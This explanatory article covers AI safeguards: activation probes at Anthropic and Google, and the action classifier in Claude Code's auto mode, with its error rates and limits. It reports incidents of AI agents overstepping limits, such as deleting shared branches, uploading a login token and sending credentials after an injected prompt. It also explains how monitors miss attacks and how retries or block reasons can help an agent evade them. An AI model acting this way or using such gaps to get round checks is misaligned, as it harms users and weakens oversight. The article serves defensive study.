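For its production system, Anthropic replaced the cheap classifier with a probe. As a language model reads or writes a token, it produces thousands of numbers at each of its layers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results to a constant. If **h** is the list of activations, **w** the list of weights and *b* the constant, the probe's estimate that the exchange is harmful is

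*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(**w**·**h** + *b*)).

The main model has already calculated **h** to produce its answer, so the probe adds only the multiplication and the sum. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this takes about 377,000 calculations per token for a probe on all layers of a model with 27 billion parameters. Running a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion calculations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

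The probe was harder to train than to run because the training labels applied to whole exchanges, while the probe had to score every token as the answer appeared. If a harmful answer and a harmless one begin with the same words, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a score of 50% for those words. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so a harmless opening had little effect on training. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens, which prevented a single odd word from triggering the probe.

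On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack contests, the best probe did better than the external classifier that used less compute and almost as well as the one that used more. The researchers had set all three to refuse the same share of ordinary conversations, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions, so using it alone would have inconvenienced chemists and biologists more often.

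In production, the probe reads every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of them to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. The program then combines the two raw scores, which are the values before the conversion to probabilities:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The external classifier therefore can't clear an exchange by itself if the probe is confident enough. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 ending on January 1, 2026, the system marked about one in 110 escalated exchanges for refusal, or 0.05% of all traffic. It ran in shadow mode, recording its verdicts without acting on them.

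The probe's cost is close to zero, so the system costs about 5.5% of what it would take to run the external classifier on everything. That is an eighth of the 0.43 units for the earlier cascade, and about a fortieth of the cost of the single exchange classifier:

| System | Relative computation | High-risk vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
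| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in a cascade | 28 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe with external classifier | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is the clearest result. The final system's refusal rate is much lower than the 0.38% reported for the original system in 2025, but Anthropic's rebuilt version of the original had a rate of only 0.073%. The two intermediate systems also refused slightly less than the final one.

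The evidence on security is encouraging but limited. Paid attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability, which didn't work on all eight forbidden questions. At the earlier cascade's rate, they would have found 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in the same number of attempts, and one or none about half the time. The system with the probe may therefore be no harder to attack than the cascade it replaced. Nobody in the paid contest found a universal jailbreak for that earlier cascade, but experts outside the contest found some with automated tools and a lot of effort.

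### Google's probes for Gemini

Google has also put probes into service, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with three Gemini models that received the same requests and a written instruction to classify them. The comparison covers requests only. Its weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss, because attacks are rare:

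| Checker | Ordinary short requests flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks in very long inputs missed | Weighted error, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 0.7% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 3.7% |
| Google's selected probe | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Simple averaging probe | 1.1% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.2% |

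The selected probe performed nearly as well as the two larger prompted models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The simple probe averages its score over the whole input. Some test inputs contained about 900,000 tokens of computer code, where a 100-token attack makes up only one part in 9,000 of the average, so the probe missed almost all such attacks.

Using the highest score instead of the average causes false positives on long inputs, because any of 900,000 tokens may score high by chance. One probe of this kind flagged 82% of the long harmless inputs. The selected probe, which Google trained only on short inputs, takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest of those averages. Another design, trained on long inputs, had a slightly lower weighted error of 2.4%, but its training took 22 times as much compute.

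Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade that passes a request if the probe's score is low, blocks it if the score is high and sends the rest to a prompted Gemini model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged about 8% of requests, the cascade had a lower error than the probe or Flash alone. The margins of error overlap, so the improvement in accuracy is uncertain, but the cascade does cost less than Flash alone. At another setting, it had a lower measured error than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost.

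The probe was much weaker against attacks that another model had rewritten to disguise them. It missed 42% of these, compared with 21% for prompted Flash. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Why a probe adds to a separate classifier

When Cunningham and colleagues combined pairs of checkers, a probe on the main model's activations and an external Haiku classifier together stopped more attacks than the Haiku classifier and another external classifier did. The probe's scores also correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the other external classifier's did. This seems surprising because the probe depends on the main model, and if that model doesn't recognise a slang name for a drug, the probe has little to detect.

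One possible explanation is that the main model has to interpret a disguised request to answer it, so its activations may contain a meaning that a smaller model can't recover from the text. This fits Ding and colleagues' finding that models answer many requests they can recognise as harmful. A jailbreak may change what the model writes without removing the signs of recognition from its activations. A probe can then use those signs even though they didn't affect the answer, whereas self-grading requires the model to put what it recognised into words.

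The comparison also made the probe look unusually independent, because both external classifiers were Anthropic models trained on the same kind of examples and so were likely to agree with each other. The researchers also measured the correlation between the classifiers' scores on attempted jailbreaks rather than between their misses. To learn how independent a probe is, they would have to pair it with a guard model from another company, pair that guard model with a second external one, and count the attacks that both members of each pair missed.

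Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a separate guard model is independent. Alibaba made Qwen3Guard by further training its general Qwen3 models. Many of the training labels came from a vote among other Qwen models, and another Qwen model corrected them. If the shop's main model is also a Qwen model, the guard model has different weights but may have learned the same standard for what is harmful. HaloGuard comes from another company, but adding it would not add a second model family, because its developers started from Qwen3.5.

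Checkers that work in different ways may share fewer errors than models with different names. Majhi and colleagues found that only 23% of the errors made by a word-counting classifier and a small neural model overlapped, which fits Yang's result with fixed rules and a language model. But that figure comes from familiar attacks, and the same word-counting method failed badly on unfamiliar ones. A developer who chooses two checkers for their low overlap should measure the overlap again on data that neither checker's developer used.

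A company that rents a closed model usually can't read its activations, so it can't train its own probe. A company that can read them has to train a new probe whenever it changes the main model, because the probe's weights fit only the activations they were trained on. An external guard model can stay in place through such a change, and its developer can update it without touching the main model. These are good reasons to use a separate guard model, even where it makes much the same errors as a probe.

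## Checks on what an agent reads and does

A harmful draft from the shop's assistant does no damage if the program discards it before anyone reads it. But if the assistant can also cancel orders, a wrong cancellation does damage when the program carries it out, so a post-check on an agent has to judge each proposed action before it runs. The pre-check also has to cover more text, because an agent takes in files, web pages and command output as it works, and any of these may contain a prompt injection.

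An agent works in a loop. The main model writes a tool call, such as a request to run a command or fetch a page. A program carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation, which the main model reads before writing the next call. A long task repeats this loop many times, so even a low error rate matters. If a check judges 200 harmless actions during a task, with a false alarm rate of 0.4% and independent errors, it will block at least one of them in 55% of such tasks. With a rate of 8.5%, it would block about 17 per task.

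### How auto mode handles an action

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often runs on a programmer's own computer. By default it used to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and paid less attention to them over time. To avoid the requests, users could turn them off, which left no protection, or run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach. A sandbox takes work to configure and interferes with tasks that need the network.

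In auto mode, a classifier decides whether to approve the agent's actions. In March, this classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general model given a prompt for the task. Anthropic designed it with past incidents in mind. Claude Code had deleted shared branches (separate lines of work in a code project) after misreading an instruction, and had uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. In both cases the agent was trying to help but did more than the user intended. Anthropic tuned the classifier to catch this kind of overreach, as well as honest mistakes such as treating a shared resource as a test copy. It can also block harmful actions caused by prompt injection.

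In one example that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent lists the branches on the shared server, selects those that match a pattern and writes a command to delete them. Auto mode handles this in three steps:

1. An injection probe scans the list of branches before the agent reads it, as it does with every tool result. If some of the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe leaves the text in place and adds a warning to keep to what the user asked for.
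2. Fixed rules let some actions through without a model's judgement. These include reading and searching files, actions the user has allowed in advance, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later.
3. The classifier judges everything else, including the command to delete the branches. It should block this command because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

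The warning in the first step protects the user only if the agent heeds it. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a stricter check in Google's browser agent. A classifier scans every page for injections while the main model plans its next step, and can block an action based on a suspicious page. A false alarm in Chrome interrupts the task, whereas in Claude Code it only adds an unnecessary warning.

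For convenience, some users set a fixed rule that allows every Python command in advance. A Python script can do almost anything, so this rule could let harmful actions skip the classifier. Auto mode therefore suspends such broad rules while it is on.

The classifier's instructions contain more than twenty default rules for blocking actions such as mass deletion, sending private data elsewhere and turning off security logs. The classifier must judge an action by what it would do, even if the command looks harmless. For instance, if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier must judge the script's contents. Users can add their own rules in ordinary language and list the services they trust.

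### What the program hides from the classifier

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The program removes the results of the tool calls and the agent's own prose, including its reasoning.

Anthropic removes the agent's prose because it might bias the classifier's decision. For example, before deleting the branches, the agent might write that the user had implicitly approved the deletion. The classifier is supposed to judge from the user's own words whether the user approved it, and it can do so more reliably if it never reads the agent's claim. Running the classifier as a separate call should also reduce self-attribution bias.

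Hostile text usually reaches an agent through tool results. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address, and the agent obeys. The classifier never reads the file, but it can still block the command for sending passwords to an address the user didn't mention. An attacker could still try to make the agent write text into the command that persuades the classifier, much as Brown and colleagues got Vicuna to include text aimed at its judge. But a command has to work when it is run, which leaves less room for persuasion than prose does.

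The main drawback is that the classifier can't determine where the agent got its information. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't distinguish an ID the agent looked up from one it made up. Anthropic has since restored some of the missing facts by having the program collect them. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code now checks for unsaved work before running a command that would discard it, and gives the classifier the result.

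Anthropic also varied how much of the transcript the classifier saw. Adding the agent's prose and the tool results made it worse at judging overreaching actions, possibly because a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's account more influence. Showing it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses but led it to block actions that users had plainly requested. For example, the command to delete a branch is the same whether the user wants the branch deleted or the deletion is a serious mistake.

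Other companies have made different choices about context. The model that approves actions in Chrome reads only a description of the proposed action and no unfiltered web content. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar feature called Auto-review, which sends the reviewing model the planned action and recent context. Anthropic's result is a reason to test whether extra context helps, though it comes from one classifier and a small set of actions.

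Hiding the agent's reasoning from the classifier also means that the classifier can't catch a bad plan whose individual steps look harmless. Anthropic regards monitoring the reasoning as a separate check that could catch such a plan. The classifier, in turn, could catch a model whose reasoning conceals its intentions but which proposes an action that breaks a rule.

Claude Code can also give part of a task to a second agent, called a subagent, which receives its instructions where a user's message would normally be. If the first agent told a subagent to delete the shared branches, a classifier watching only the subagent would treat that instruction as the user's own request. The classifier therefore checks the instructions before the subagent starts, while it can still compare them with what the user wrote. It also reviews the subagent's actions at the end, in case an injection took over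 partway through. If this review finds a problem, Claude Code still delivers the results but attaches a warning.

### The error rates of the two stages

The classifier is a two-stage cascade that uses the same model for both stages. In the first stage, the model answers yes or no without reasoning and is told to block if in doubt. In the second, it reconsiders only the flagged actions and reasons before deciding. The prompts for the two stages differ only in their final instruction, so the second can reuse almost all the computation from the first.

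Anthropic tested the stages on three sets of actions:

| Actions tested | Error measured | After stage one | After stage two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode usable, because the first alone would block about one harmless action in twelve. But the second stage of a cascade can't catch what the first missed, and it can release actions that the first was right to block. The figures imply that this happened to about 11% of the overreaching actions and 4% of the data leaks that the first stage had caught.

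The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions, 9 of which were missed. Even if these were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%. But they came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or where it was flagged afterwards. The set therefore excludes overreaching that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

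Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off permission requests, but arguably worse for people who read each request carefully.

### When the classifier misreads consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code), and the agent runs a force-push, which overwrites the history of the shared copy. The classifier detects the force-push but allows it because the user's request seems related. It can make the same mistake when the user approved a similar action earlier in the session.

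A classifier that was better at recognising harm would still make this mistake, because it also needs to determine how much the user's words covered, and people often give short instructions that leave this unclear. Anthropic tried changing the prompt but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Under the current rules, a general request doesn't authorise a specific dangerous action. Anthropic gives the example that "clean up the repo" doesn't permit a force-push, while "force-push this branch" does. Approval normally covers only one action, and for a few actions, such as sending private data outside, the user's approval makes no difference. These rules directly address the typical miss, but the same kind of model still has to apply them.

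*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the target, the acceptable extent of the changes or the level of risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of those it should have blocked.

This is partly because 36.8% of the 253 actions were edits inside the project folder, which never reach the classifier. One group of tasks involved clearing away old files and other leftovers. The usual command-line tool was sometimes unavailable, and the agent then edited the files that record the system's state, which had much the same effect. The miss rate for this group was 92.9%. The exemption for project edits is based on the assumption that dangerous actions will go through a command. Anthropic's current version makes an exception for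 certain protected files, including those that run code whenever a terminal opens, but most project files are still exempt.

The exemption explains only some of the errors. The classifier judged the other 160 actions, and it blocked 29.7% of the unsafe ones and 31.9% of the safe ones, so on these tasks its verdicts were about as useful as guessing.

Ji and colleagues made the tasks ambiguous on purpose, and they don't regard their result as contradicting Anthropic's 17%. Most of an agent's work is less ambiguous. People may also disagree about what a vague request permits, so some of the errors may depend on how the researchers interpreted it. Still, users most need a check on overreach when their requests are ambiguous, and the check did very little on these requests.

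### What the agent does after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the program returns the denial to the agent with a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. In the branch example, the agent could show the user a list and ask which branches to delete. A false alarm then leads to one retry instead of ending the task, which matters if more than half of long tasks will have at least one.

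Retries also give an overreaching agent more chances. If each of three attempts had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because the attempts would be similar and the classifier would tend to judge them alike. The reason given for a block could also help the agent evade the next one. In most sessions, the reason is now just the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", which gives the agent less help with either complying or evading.

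Auto mode therefore pauses after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, and asks the user to decide. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, three independent false alarms in a row would be extremely rare, so a run of blocks suggests a persistent problem. The agent may be repeatedly attempting something the user wouldn't want, or the classifier may be making the same mistake each time. According to Anthropic's documentation, the second is the usual cause, because the classifier often lacks information about the user's systems. In either case, the user can supply information that neither model has.

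An unattended run has no user to ask, so in March the program ended such a run when it reached the limit. The current documentation says the program now lets the agent continue, though it still refuses the blocked action. This prevents repeated false alarms from ending a long task, but it removes a safeguard from runs that nobody is watching.

The program also fails closed if the classifier's reply is unreadable or no verdict arrives.

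Codex follows a similar procedure after a denial. According to OpenAI, the reviewing model gives a reason, and the agent must find a materially safer approach or stop and ask the user. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) present this review as a replacement for human approval of actions outside the agent's sandbox. OpenAI reports that the reviewer approves about 99% of the actions it reviews, and that sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval. Chrome's agent likewise gets feedback when the checking model rejects an action, and can hand control back to the user after repeated failures.

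### A comparison with human approval

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced on August 7 that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, and its classifier now normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5.

To compare auto mode with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The researchers also had auto mode judge the same commands. Anthropic's published totals imply the following split:

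| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 (89%) |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 (11%) |
| Total | 143 (13.6%) | 910 (86.4%) | 1,053 |

If the testers and auto mode had both reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 943, six more than auto mode alone. The testers blocked about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so their misses overlapped with auto mode's. People who approve commands inattentively therefore add little as a second check.

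Fatigue explains only some of the testers' misses, because even early in a session they blocked only about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more requests, they blocked about 5%. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose files were at risk. Even so, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests in practice, and many probably don't read each one closely.

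The study doesn't compare auto mode with careful review, and a clearly dangerous command is easier to judge than the ambiguous actions in Ji and colleagues' test. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it would still have allowed 11% of the commands.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. A model found that 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This fits the result with the testers but is weaker evidence. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the safety systems may not flag sessions in both modes equally well.

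### Tests with injected instructions

Two outside companies tested auto mode against deliberate attacks before it became the default. Apollo Research, a safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code project was public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the shared attacks and a second set that Anthropic never received. On the second set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, so the improvement wasn't limited to the attacks Anthropic had studied.

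The other company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt injections ten times each on several models:

| Model and agent | Attacks that succeeded without a reviewer | With a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted almost every attack without auto mode, so auto mode contributed little to the 0% that Anthropic presents as its result. The Codex results give clearer evidence that a reviewer helps, because Auto-review prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the test doesn't measure resistance to an attacker who adapts to a newer model and its classifier. OpenAI has also updated Auto-review since then.

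Outside testers later reported successful injections against Claude Code in auto mode. In The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, one researcher paraphrases Anthropic's reply as saying the classifier makes a best effort and is "not a security guarantee". Anthropic's documentation also warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety, and recommends human review for sensitive operations. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes auto mode as a layer of protection to use inside a sandbox, not in place of it, because any defence that depends on a model's judgement will miss something.

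That article also describes an attack that a check on the user's intentions is poorly suited to stopping. In a February 2026 exercise, before auto mode's release, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code. The prompt's ordinary setup steps hid an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came in the user's own message, which auto mode's classifier treats as evidence of consent. The newer rule against sending private data outside, which applies even if the user asks for it, might block such a command, but only if the classifier recognises what the command does. A sandbox that blocks the agent's access to the credentials and the outside address doesn't depend on that judgement.
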